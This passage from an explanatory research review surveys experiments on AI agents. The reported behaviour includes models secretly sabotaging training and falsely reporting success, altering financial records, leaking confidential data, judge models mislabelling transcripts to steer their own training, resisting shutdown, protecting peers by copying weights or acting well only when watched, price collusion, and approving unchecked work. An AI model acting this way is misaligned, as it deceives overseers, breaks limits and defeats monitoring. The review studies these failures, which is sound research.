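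Vaid tested how far cheating would spread in networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no label marked its code as accepted. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%.

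Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results are therefore better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it would begin in ordinary use.

### Ideas and biases that pass between agents

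An idea can also spread if it leads each agent that adopts it to persuade others. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied this in teams of six coding agents. They instructed one agent to promote an idea, such as the welfare of whales or the supremacy of AI over people. At first, that agent could reach the others only through messages. They counted an agent as a convert if it clearly advocated the idea in its own memory file at the end. In one run, agents dropped their assigned work and started writing software to translate whale calls.

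Harmful ideas generally spread less than harmless ones. The idea of AI supremacy spread through teams of Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 but not through teams of GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even where it spread, seriously harmful actions were rare. Spread was also much weaker when the first agent could contact only one teammate, who would have to persuade the rest.

The second experiment removed this dependence on the original source. Agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost their conversation history. Those that had taken up the idea went on to meet new agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that if an idea is passed on in each meeting with probability p, it tends to spread exponentially once each carrier meets more than 1/p others. Agents that had stored the message in the file that sets their standing instructions passed it on in 55% of meetings, so each would need to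 meet only two others for the idea to spread this way. Agents that had stored it in another file passed it on in 17% of meetings, so each would need to meet six.

A message can change as it spreads between agents. In some chains, each agent retold the message in its own words, and the original ideology faded while the agents kept passing the message on. One message about American dominance became a message about the type of computer the agents ran on. A tester who looks only for the original idea could therefore wrongly conclude that the spread had stopped.

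These rates come from conditions that favoured spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues used an automated search to find messages that spread well, and they let agents rewrite their own standing instructions. Agents with tasks to do were less likely to pass a message on, mostly because the work distracted them. A short warning about self-spreading ideas stopped nearly all transmission, even when the researchers searched for messages that would overcome it. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, there were several attempts to spread such messages, but there is no evidence that any was very successful.

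Messages may also carry a bias that nobody can see. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) told the first of six agents to favour a number that the model happened to associate with a particular animal. Each agent then passed a message to the next. The researchers discarded the few conversations that named the animal, then asked every agent for its favourite animal.

The sixth agent named the lion 3.1 times as often as an agent that had had no conversation. But talking about randomly chosen numbers also raised the rate, and the sixth agent named the lion 2.1 times as often as after those conversations. The effect generally faded with distance. At the sixth agent, it was clearly distinguishable from the effect of random numbers for only three of the ten animals.

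Weckbecker and colleagues also tested truthfulness in a chain of three agents, comparing numbers linked to more accurate answers with numbers linked to less accurate ones. The average gap between the two conditions was 1.0 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 for the third. The third agent scored about 74% in both conditions, compared with 78.7% for an agent with neutral instructions and no conversation, so most of the loss came from having the conversation at all. The models were small and from 2024, and a number linked to accuracy in one model may not be linked to it in another.

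Agents can also influence one another without an instigator. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), copies of one model repeatedly chose between two opinions after seeing how many others held each. Starting from an even split, they settled on one opinion, but when enough of them started with the other, they settled on that instead. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B did not show this effect when given one of the same pairs of opinions. The outcome can thus depend on a group's initial opinions as well as on what its members would choose alone. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* adds that plans to produce an aligned model in training may not catch misalignment that arises during deployment.

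### When groups are more reliable than their members

If three checkers each miss 10% of faulty repairs independently, all three will miss one faulty repair in a thousand. If they all miss the same faulty repairs, the second and third checkers add nothing and the group still misses 10%. A group can therefore outperform its members, provided they fail for different reasons.

Using different models is one way to make agents more independent. A bias carried by a number should stop spreading when it reaches a model that doesn't associate that number with the bias, and Anderson recommends that monitors come from a different model family than the agents they watch. But models with different names are not necessarily independent. In Vaid's experiments, accepted cheats spread among all the OpenAI models tested and among two open models from other developers.

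A well-specified interface limits what one agent can pass to the next. When agents that had seen a cheat accepted continued to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% for agents that started with an empty file. Agrawal and colleagues suggest a different kind of separation, dividing the work so that the effects of the agents' actions roughly add up, because that is when corrigibility carries over.

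Independent checks can protect the result even when they do not change how agents behave. An AI code reviewer in Vaid's study rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the shared file also cheated.

Developers have published few tests of whole groups. According to Anderson, the only ones in their system cards (the reports that accompany new models) are Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses, and some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5. *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* describes a test that researchers working with the UK AI Security Institute are building of how misalignment spreads by several routes.

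## Experiments on one agent in a controlled setting

Vaid could trace the spread of cheating to the shared file because the runs compared differed mainly in what that file showed. This method is simpler with a single agent because no other agent can react to what the experimenter changes.

### Changing one thing at a time

In the basic design, a researcher keeps the model, the scaffold and the task fixed, changes one feature of the environment and runs each version many times. The effect of the feature is the difference between two rates:

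effect = P(act | feature present) − P(act | feature absent).

Suppose, in an invented example, that the online shop's agent lacks the password to the customer database. In one version, the error message reads "access denied". In the other, it adds that the security team has closed the database. The agent searches private files for the password in 60 of 200 runs (30%) with the short message and in 36 of 200 (18%) with the long one. The 95% confidence interval for this 12-point fall runs from about 4 to 20 points. With only 20 runs of each version, the interval for the same fall would run from −14 to 38 points, so chance could easily explain the fall.

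If nothing else differed, the added words caused the fall. This is harder to establish with people, because a person who has seen one message remembers it when the other appears. Psychologists therefore usually show each message to a different group and rely on random assignment to make the groups alike. Researchers can show the same agent both messages, because it can start again with no memory of the first.

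The conclusion holds only for this model, scaffold and task, and it doesn't show which features of the added words mattered. The words make the message longer, mention people and make clear that somebody put the barrier there on purpose. To separate these features, the researcher needs more versions, such as an equally long message that attributes the barrier to a network fault.

Researchers also choose how realistic to make the test environment. According to Cherep, Singh and Maes, existing environments tend to be either realistic benchmarks built around task success or abstract setups that isolate one capacity. They recommend making controlled changes inside realistic environments.

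### Choosing between two products

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, describes experiments on agents in a web shop. The researchers' software, ABxLab, sits between the website and the agent. When the agent opens a page, ABxLab changes part of it before the agent receives it, for example by adding "This product is a best seller!" under a product's name. The researchers therefore do not have to build their own shop for each experiment.

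In each run, the agent had two product pages open and had to put the better product in the basket. Both products came from the same category, with ratings at most 10 percentage points apart and prices at most 50% apart. Each of 17 models was tested on 1,500 set-ups, which combined ten persuasive texts, 50 product pairs and three conditions (text on neither product, on the first or on the second). Cherep and colleagues then repeated the runs with pairs that had equal ratings, and again after ABxLab had also made the prices equal. Thirty people made 1,500 choices between the original pairs.

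The table shows by how many percentage points each feature raised a product's chance of being chosen.

| | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, ratings equal | Persuasive text | Persuasive text, ratings and prices equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
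| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | not tested | 9.9 | not tested |

GPT-5 seems to choose by rating first, by price if the ratings tie, and by the persuasive text if the prices tie too. The original pairs alone would not have shown this, because the rating often decided the choice, leaving price with no effect. GPT-4.1 Nano ignored all three features and nearly always took the product it had viewed first.

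Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more easily swayed than people on every dimension they measured. Averaged over rating, price, text and viewing order, the effects were about 7 points for people and between 13 and 31 for the models. But on the original pairs, persuasive text swayed 9 of the 17 models less than it swayed people. The text had its largest effects on the models in pairs with equal ratings and prices, which the people never saw. An average over thirty people can also hide strong tastes that cancel out, for instance if some always buy the cheaper product and others distrust it, whereas running one model 1,500 times is more like asking one person 1,500 times.

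A large effect is not necessarily a mistake, either. If a customer has stated no preferences, choosing the better-rated of two similar products is reasonable, and "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", one of the most effective texts, offers a real saving. Cherep and colleagues reply that ratings often track objective quality poorly, yet agents treat them as almost decisive. Viewing order is a clearer case of bias, since it carries no information about the product. When ratings were equal, most models favoured one position, usually the second. The customer loses little from this if the products are equally good, but a seller could lose many sales.

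Six of the models also received a sentence about the user. The persuasive texts lost nearly all their effect when this sentence said that the user distrusts expert recommendations. When it said that the user values them highly, the agents almost always followed the texts and largely ignored price and rating. The agents may therefore have been susceptible in the main experiment partly because they had to guess what the user wanted. But a customer who mentions a tight budget may get the cheapest product even when a slightly more expensive one is much better.

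In the experiment, models that are now more than a year old chose between two products described in text. The experiment's exact figures may not hold for a page of forty products with photographs.

### Opposite strategies with similar scores

In an earlier study with a more abstract setting, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) adapted a game that psychologists had already used with people. The player must choose one of several baskets, each containing unknown numbers of different prizes. The player knows what each kind of prize is worth and can spend 2 points to reveal how many of one kind a basket holds. The moves therefore show how much information the player thought was worth the points.

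GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always chose a basket without uncovering anything. GPT-4o Mini uncovered a lot, often in multiples of five, which suggests that it was opening whole rows or columns. On average, GPT-3.5 Turbo earned 146.5 points and GPT-4o Mini 143.0, compared with 160.9 for people and 150 for random choice. The two models had similarly low scores, but GPT-3.5 Turbo uncovered too little and GPT-4o Mini too much.

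In some games, the player could accept a default basket at the start. People ended up with that basket in 88% of these games, compared with 51% when it wasn't offered. GPT-4o, o3-Mini and Claude 3 Haiku accepted it almost every time. They earned 179.5 points, slightly more than people's 174.9, because the default was usually a good choice.

Suggestions led to worse results. When the game began by suggesting one basket, people chose it 37% of the time and the models chose it between 62% and 99% of the time. Every model earned less than people did, including GPT-4o, which had matched people in games without a suggestion. So following a nudge can help or hurt, depending on who designed it. Asking the models to reason step by step or showing them examples of human play changed some choices but did not remove their sensitivity to nudges. Cherep and colleagues suspect that models learn to go along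 with suggestions when developers train them on people's approval, but they did not test this.

### Scenarios built to provoke misconduct

Some conduct is too rare or too serious to turn up in a shopping task, so researchers construct situations that might bring it out. The best-known examples date from 2025, when models in simulated companies blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing this behaviour in its own models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four newer scenarios, tested on models from six developers.

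Lynch and colleagues used Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which an auditor model follows a written scenario and plays the people and systems that the tested agent deals with. They revised their scenarios until they found a transcript that clearly showed harmful conduct, and they read the transcripts themselves. For three of the scenarios, they then ran a fixed version 20 times on each tested model and used GPT-5.5 to sort the results into categories.

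Harmful compliance is when an agent carries out a harmful request, and agentic misalignment is when it pursues an aim of its own against its instructions. One scenario produced both. GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who was closing his start-up and had paid himself $35,000 of the company's money. At his request, it sent all 11 investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, answered one investor's question without mentioning the payment, and removed the payment from the records. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes.

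In other runs, GPT-5.5 recognised the fraud and declined to help, or it gave the lawyer facts from Marcus's private files and warned the investors while Marcus was away. Lynch and colleagues count the warning as a failure too, because the agent took an irreversible step and could have been wrong about his guilt. They think it should have refused to help and done nothing more. Someone who puts the investors' interests first may disagree, but a developer that allows such warnings must also accept that some will be false.

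In the sabotage scenario, a research team was about to remove a model's internal features associated with introspection. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the team's assistant, objected, but the project lead overruled it. Gemini then replaced the data for the procedure with zeros, so the training ran normally but removed nothing, and reported success. It admitted the change only when the lead asked whether the run had used the approved files.

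The third scenario involved an AI company that had apparently exaggerated a safety result. Claude Opus 4.5 raised the matter with management, which told it to drop it. When the system later blocked its email to outside auditors, the model gave the evidence to a hesitant employee and helped her word a question to researchers at other companies.

The table shows, for some of the models, the number of runs out of 20 in which the judge found the behaviour. In the third scenario, the judge counted a run only if the agent itself sent out confidential information. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable automated judge for the coaching, which consists of messages that each look reasonable on their own.

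| | Secret sabotage | Open interference | Altered financial records | Leaked information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

DeepSeek V4 altered the records every time but never secretly sabotaged the training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not alter the records but often interfered with the training openly. These differences would not be visible in a single misalignment score.

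Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of each model's rate. Gemini secretly sabotaged in 11 runs, which gives a 95% interval of 34% to 74%, and a model that never did so in 20 runs could still have a true rate as high as 16%. Lynch and colleagues also refined the sabotage scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so other models that showed no sabotage may have done so under a version nobody tried. The auditor also writes its part afresh in each run, so the models did not all face exactly the same environment, whereas in the web shop they did.

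### Judges that care about the verdict

The fourth scenario concerns judging and again uses the one-factor design. Lynch and colleagues chose 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an operator's instruction, such as to help with mass surveillance, on ethical grounds. Judges running on various models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled whether the agent in each transcript had followed the instruction. Because the agent had always refused, the correct label was "non-compliant".

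The researchers varied one sentence of the judge's prompt. In one version, the developer would use transcripts labelled non-compliant to train the behaviour they showed out of future models. In another, it would do the same with transcripts labelled compliant. A third version left the sentence out.

Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 86% of calls when the correct label would have trained refusals away. Its error rate was 17% when the consequence was reversed and 28% without the sentence stating the consequence. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3% when the consequence was reversed. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 were wrong in only 1% to 14% of calls in the first version, but the transcripts concerned values that Claude models tend to defend, and other models might mislabel transcripts about something else.

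The label is open to dispute because a model that refuses an operator may be obeying its developer's guidelines. This cannot explain the difference between the versions, since the transcripts and the question stayed the same, but it does affect the overall error rate. When Lynch and colleagues defined compliance more strictly, Mythos Preview's error rate fell from 86% to 7%, and it declined to label most other cases. Even with the original definition and an explicit option to decline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the wrong label in 27% of calls.

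The Petri auditor has the same weakness. When Lynch and colleagues asked it to label the agent it had just tested, auditors running on Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all 10 runs, and auditors running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 7 of 10. GPT-5.4 made no errors, and neither did the two Claude models when the consequence was reversed. Using a judge from a different developer may therefore help. Not telling the judge what the labels are for may also help, although Mythos Preview still made many errors when its prompt did not mention this.

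Small technical choices can also change such figures. Claude Opus 4.8 at first appeared to mislabel 50% of calls. The rate rose to 74% when Lynch and colleagues allowed it to write about three times as much, because the old limit had cut off some answers before the label.

Researchers have strong reasons to automate this work despite such problems. In *The AI Behavioral Observatory (AIBO)*, Shapiro, Meincke and colleagues (2026) present an open-source tool for running large numbers of controlled experiments on AI systems. After a year of building and using it, they describe AI as an active collaborator in the research and say they get from a question to evidence faster. People still have to check the judgements. AgentHabit's judge usually agreed with people, but it was labelling everyday habits, and agreement on those is weak evidence about labels that a judge has an incentive to distort.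 The error bars reported by Lynch and colleagues cover variation between runs but not the judge's mistakes.

### Agents that protect other agents

An agent's behaviour can also depend on what it believes about another agent, even if that agent never does anything. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave models routine tasks that, if completed correctly, would lead to the shutdown of a second agent, the peer. The working paper that Fortune (2026) reported on in April covered seven models, and the version at ICML, a machine-learning conference, covers eight.

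The peer exists only as files and a record of past dealings. In the main setup, the tested agent works for a fictional company and retrieves a memory of games in which it and the peer had to trust each other. The peer's trust score is 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10, depending on the condition. One task is to move files from a server before the company closes it down. The company's notice limits the move to files updated in 2025 or later, but the peer's weights (the numbers that make up the model) date from 2024. An agent that moves them anyway saves the peer. Another task is to grade the peer's work, which deserves a mark low enough to trigger its shutdown.

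All eight models protected the peer in at least some ways, by inflating grades, disabling the shutdown setting, copying the weights or behaving well only when they expected monitoring. The highest rate was 99%. The models also protected uncooperative peers, though less often than cooperative ones. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt did not mention protecting the peer.

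The effect of the trust score is the best-supported causal result, because the tasks stayed the same while the score changed. It is less certain that the agents were protecting a peer specifically, since a cautious worker might copy any valuable file before a server closes. The prompt also encouraged initiative by telling the agent that it could not ask for clarification and did not need permission to complete the task.

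A follow-up by the same team, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, adds versions that test such explanations. One leaves out the passage about initiative, and another replaces the peer's weights with a database of customer transactions. If agents copied the database just as often, care for valuable files would be enough to explain why they copied the weights. Other versions use the names of real AI companies or add explicit instructions to comply. The team also reproduced the behaviour in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two scaffolds that programmers use for ordinary work.

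An independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the eight models and found effects in the same direction in most scenarios. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team reran Gemini 3 Flash with an unchanged setup and also got results that differed from the published ones. Google may have changed the model without changing its name. If so, nobody outside the company can repeat the original experiment exactly.

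The replication's most informative change was to replace the peer AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. The four models tested showed no significant difference in how much they protected the human and the AI. With about 50 runs per condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but the result is evidence against the idea that agents are especially loyal to other AI systems. The behaviour called "peer-preservation" may be part of a general reluctance to let a colleague come to harm.

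More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect the peer more often, but GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less often. In a smaller experiment on OLMo-3-7B, whose developer publishes checkpoints from different stages of training, the total across four kinds of misconduct barely changed during the later stages. The model copied weights less often but more often behaved well only when monitored, so a test of copying alone would have suggested that training had removed much of the misconduct.

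### From an action to a motive

One objection to contrived scenarios is that no real company would put an agent in such a position. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations reproduce real deployments imperfectly and that models may recognise them as tests. They present the cases as early warnings that show developers what to measure, and advise against reading the rates as forecasts. This is a fair defence of searching for failures, but finding out how often anything similar happens in ordinary use takes other kinds of evidence.

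Wording can also produce or remove much of an effect. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials in which thirteen models had a simple task to finish while a mechanism was set to shut them down. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the mechanism. How often they did so depended on the strength and clarity of the instruction to allow shutdown. The models obeyed this instruction less when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, although developers generally intend the system prompt to take priority.

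This sensitivity makes it hard to give one number for a model's resistance to shutdown, but it also makes explanations testable, because different motives predict different responses to a change in wording. A reader commenting on *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* suggests that the models' training may explain their resistance, and that they have no wish to survive. Developers train them on automatically graded tasks, and they may still act as though a hidden grader will score the finished task. If so, resistance should disappear when the prompt states that allowing the shutdown earns full marks. A model that valued its own survival would have less reason to change its behaviour.

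An agent's written reasoning is another kind of evidence. Before the sabotage, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that cancelling the job would alert its colleagues, who would probably restart it, and that it therefore had to act subtly, which makes an innocent mistake unlikely. In the replication, an automated classifier labelled 99% of Kimi K2.5's misaligned transcripts as acknowledging the conflict with its instructions and giving a reason for going ahead. But a model's stated reasons are not always what caused its action, so Lynch and colleagues also check them against similar runs. The judges' reasoning about future training is stronger evidence because their labels changed when one sentence reversed the consequence.

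## Experiments with groups in games, markets and shared decisions

Someone has to judge whether an agent in a contrived scenario did wrong, and may be mistaken. Games avoid much of this problem. The researcher sets the payoff for each combination of moves, calculates how players who cared only about the payoff would act, and compares the agents' moves with that benchmark. But games leave out most of what agents deal with at work.

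### The repeated pricing game

Suppose three online shops sell the same kettle, which costs each of them €10. Every day they set their prices at the same moment, and 120 customers buy from the cheapest shop as long as it charges no more than €20. If all three charge €20, each serves 40 customers and makes a profit of €400. If one shop cuts its price to €19.99, it gets all 120 customers and makes almost €1,200. The other shops have the same reason to undercut, so if they compete only once, the price falls to about €10.

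If the shops meet again, they can punish undercutting. Suppose each charges €20 until someone undercuts, and €10 from then on. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one euro earned in the next round. A shop that keeps to the high price earns 400 + 400δ + 400δ² + …, which adds up to 400/(1 − δ). One that undercuts earns about 1,200 once and nothing afterwards. With n shops, each gets a share 1/n of the total profit, so the high price can last if

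1/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The limit is 0.67 for three shops and 0.875 for eight. If a shop values future profits as much as current ones but any round may be the last, δ is the chance of another round. The condition is then met if the shops expect to compete for at least n rounds.

The formula gives the conditions under which a high price can last, but charging €10 in every round is also stable, and so is any price in between. An experiment can show which of these outcomes agents reach. If everyone knows which round is the last, the high price should not hold in any round. Nobody can punish undercutting in the last round, so the price falls there. The shops then have no reason to avoid undercutting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first.

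Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing experiment in which three to eight agents had the same wholesale price and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One said in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When they had no direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by using a public board that listed every agent's price.

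The formula helps explain why removing the private channel was not enough. Sellers only need to see one another's prices to punish one another, and the public board showed those prices. A channel mainly helps sellers choose among the many prices they could sustain. The formula implies that eight sellers should find a high price harder to sustain than three, but Anthropic does not break the results down by group size. It also does not report the number of runs or how long the agents expected to trade, so nobody can check whether the condition on δ held.

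### When matching prices count as collusion

Sellers in perfect competition also match prices to the penny, because they all charge cost. If the kettle shops all charge €10.00, they are competing, but if they all charge €17.40, they probably are not. Interpreting a match therefore requires the price level, which Anthropic does not give for the agents without a channel. The sellers' response to a price cut would also be informative. If one seller cuts its price and the others start a temporary price war before returning to the old price, they are behaving as the punishment strategy predicts.

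Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had already looked for such responses in an experiment from the winter of 2023–24, reported in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods without communicating. Nobody told the agents to collude, and they did not know that their competitor was a program. Their prices and profits were above the competitive level.

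Small differences in the instructions affected the prices agents set. One version told agents to avoid actions that undermine profitability, while another reminded them that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to high prices, but the first led to higher ones and to total profits close to a monopolist's. To test why, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence. A sentence about avoiding price wars raised the agent's price by about 5% of a monopolist's mark-up, and one about undercutting lowered it by about as much.

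The evidence of punishment is weaker. After a rival changed its price, an agent moved its own price by about 10% of that change under the first instruction and about 2% under the second. Both responses are far milder than permanently returning to pricing at cost. The high prices may therefore have come partly from caution about cutting prices, with little actual retaliation. Fish and colleagues report that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

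Whether such pricing is collusion depends on the definition. Fish and colleagues say learning algorithms collude when they produce prices above the competitive level without anyone designing them to. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* requires "secretive cooperation that harms another party". An agreement in a private channel meets both definitions, while independent caution about price cuts meets only the first, although customers pay the same in either case. The sellers' owners may not know which their agents are doing. Fish and colleagues cite Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, who warned companies that blaming the model does not count as compliance.

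### The same tendency with the opposite result

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players do well if both cooperate, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. For example, each player might earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Keeping the kettle price high is cooperation in this kind of game. Yet when Anthropic let agents communicate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

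Anthropic attributes both results to agents acting alike when they share a model and see similar information. It does not explain why the agents cooperated in one game and defected in the other. Each agent may have planned to defect shortly before it expected the others to. Copies that reason alike would then choose the same moment, and none would gain the advantage it expected.

Similarity also hurts agents that share a limited resource. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get their jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million. Sending 30 requests a second may help one agent get ahead, but it fails when every agent does it.

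### Agents that approve work they have not checked

In the pricing game, agents gain by keeping prices high together. *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) studied pairs of agents that were supposed to check each other. The description here comes from *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which reuses the environment. In each of ten episodes, both agents complete a task, such as finding out whether a piece of code has a bug. They exchange messages and then accept or reject each other's work. An agent may accept only if it has received the other's complete work log.

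The log never arrives. It usually runs to between 3,000 and 17,000 characters, while each agent can send five messages of 200 characters. The agents can still obey the rule by rejecting everything, but this costs them reward. The game pays 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was actually correct. If the work is correct with probability p, the expected reward is

accept: 10p; reject: 10(1 − p).

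In Luo and colleagues' runs of one model, the work was correct 87% of the time, so accepting it earned 8.7 points on average and rejecting it earned 1.3. Breaking the rule earns more points whenever p, the probability that the work is correct, is above one half, and the advantage grows as agents get better at their tasks.

Shi, Zhang and Yang count an episode as collusive when both agents accept without the log. Across ten models, 93.6% of runs contained at least one such episode. Luo and colleagues calculated the results in the table from the released transcripts, using ten runs per model.

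| | Episodes in which both accepted | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 84% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 86% |

Task ability does not explain these differences well. Gemma solved more tasks than Gemini 3.7 Flash but approved unchecked work far less often. Ten runs are too few to rank models whose rates are close.

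The rule-breaking develops over time. In Luo and colleagues' runs of Qwen3.6-27B, neither agent accepted without the log in the first episode, but both did in 97.5% of episodes after the sixth. After each episode, the agents wrote private notes that they could read later. In the transcripts from the original study, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a note loosening the rule before they first broke it. After such a note, agents that had been rejecting switched to accepting the next time in 64% of cases, compared with 11% after other notes.

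### Is "collusion" the right word?

In the pricing game, a seller profits from a high price only if the other sellers keep their prices high too. In the checking game, accepting is rewarded regardless of what the partner does, so neither agent needs the other's cooperation. Two agents may therefore both break the rule only because each has learned from the same feedback that accepting is rewarded.

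Luo and colleagues' results support this reading. They trained a version of Qwen3.6-27B that rarely accepted work without checking the log, and paired it with an untrained version. The untrained agent still accepted unchecked work in 69% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when its partner was also untrained. If it had been accepting work as a favour that it expected its partner to return, this rate should have fallen further, because the trained partner rarely returned the favour.

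In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested what sustains the behaviour. Pairs of agents played a shorter version of the game until both had accepted unchecked work in two episodes. Cahyono then resumed play from each pair's saved history with one thing changed. The table shows how often both agents accepted in the next four or five episodes, with 15 histories per model.

| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
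|---|---|---|---|
| None, the reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude, so the reward starts the collusion, but the agents' memory can then sustain it. Cahyono selected pairs that had already colluded, and pairs that take longer to start colluding might also stop more easily.

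When one agent was replaced and the reward stopped, the remaining agent still accepted unchecked work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model, although the newcomer never did. When the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept unchecked work too. With Gemini, the pair colluded within five episodes in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were new. By contrast, according to Cahyono, collusion between older pricing programs that learn by trial and error breaks down when a new rival arrives, because it depends on the rival they trained with.

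In 9 of the 45 histories, the agents explicitly agreed to accept in the episode where both first accepted. Agents that made no such agreement still broke a rule they could have obeyed, although their instructions told them to maximise reward "while complying with the current verdict policy". A company that requires complete records would not want its checkers to decide that summaries are enough.

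But correctness still affected the agents' decisions. When Cahyono lifted the message limit and made one agent's work faulty, agents that had been colluding accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. This fits better with a learned belief that summaries are good enough than with a pact to approve everything. Cahyono calls the start of the behaviour a reasonable adaptation and sees its persistence after the reward stops as the real problem. "Collusion" fits the nine pairs that had an agreement, but "shared rule-breaking" would be more accurate for most of the others.

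Other experiments show behaviour that is more clearly collusion. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools*, offered agents in two games a secret way to work together and described it as unfair and harmful to others. The agents still used it when it gave them an advantage. *Colosseum* (2026), a system for auditing groups of agents, counts agents as colluding only if they act on a plan to collude, because they may discuss one without carrying it out.

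### How groups settle on a convention

Agents can also settle on the same behaviour when no option is better than another, as people do with greetings. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; final version in *Science Advances*, 2025). In each round, two of 24 agents each chose one of ten letters. They gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent had a record of its last five meetings and was not told that it belonged to a group.

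Every group ended up using a single letter. Groups running three of the four models did so by about round 15, and groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even with models that had no preference on their first move. If the letters were interchangeable, groups should have settled on each equally often.

A simpler version with only two letters, Q and M, shows how this can happen. On their first choice, Llama 3.1 agents picked M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with no preference. They nearly always kept their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. A bias appeared at the third choice, where agents that had played M and then Q, with a mismatch both times, went back to M in 85% of cases, while agents that had played Q and then M with the same results went back to Q in only 45%. This difference gave M a small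 lead, which grew in later meetings.

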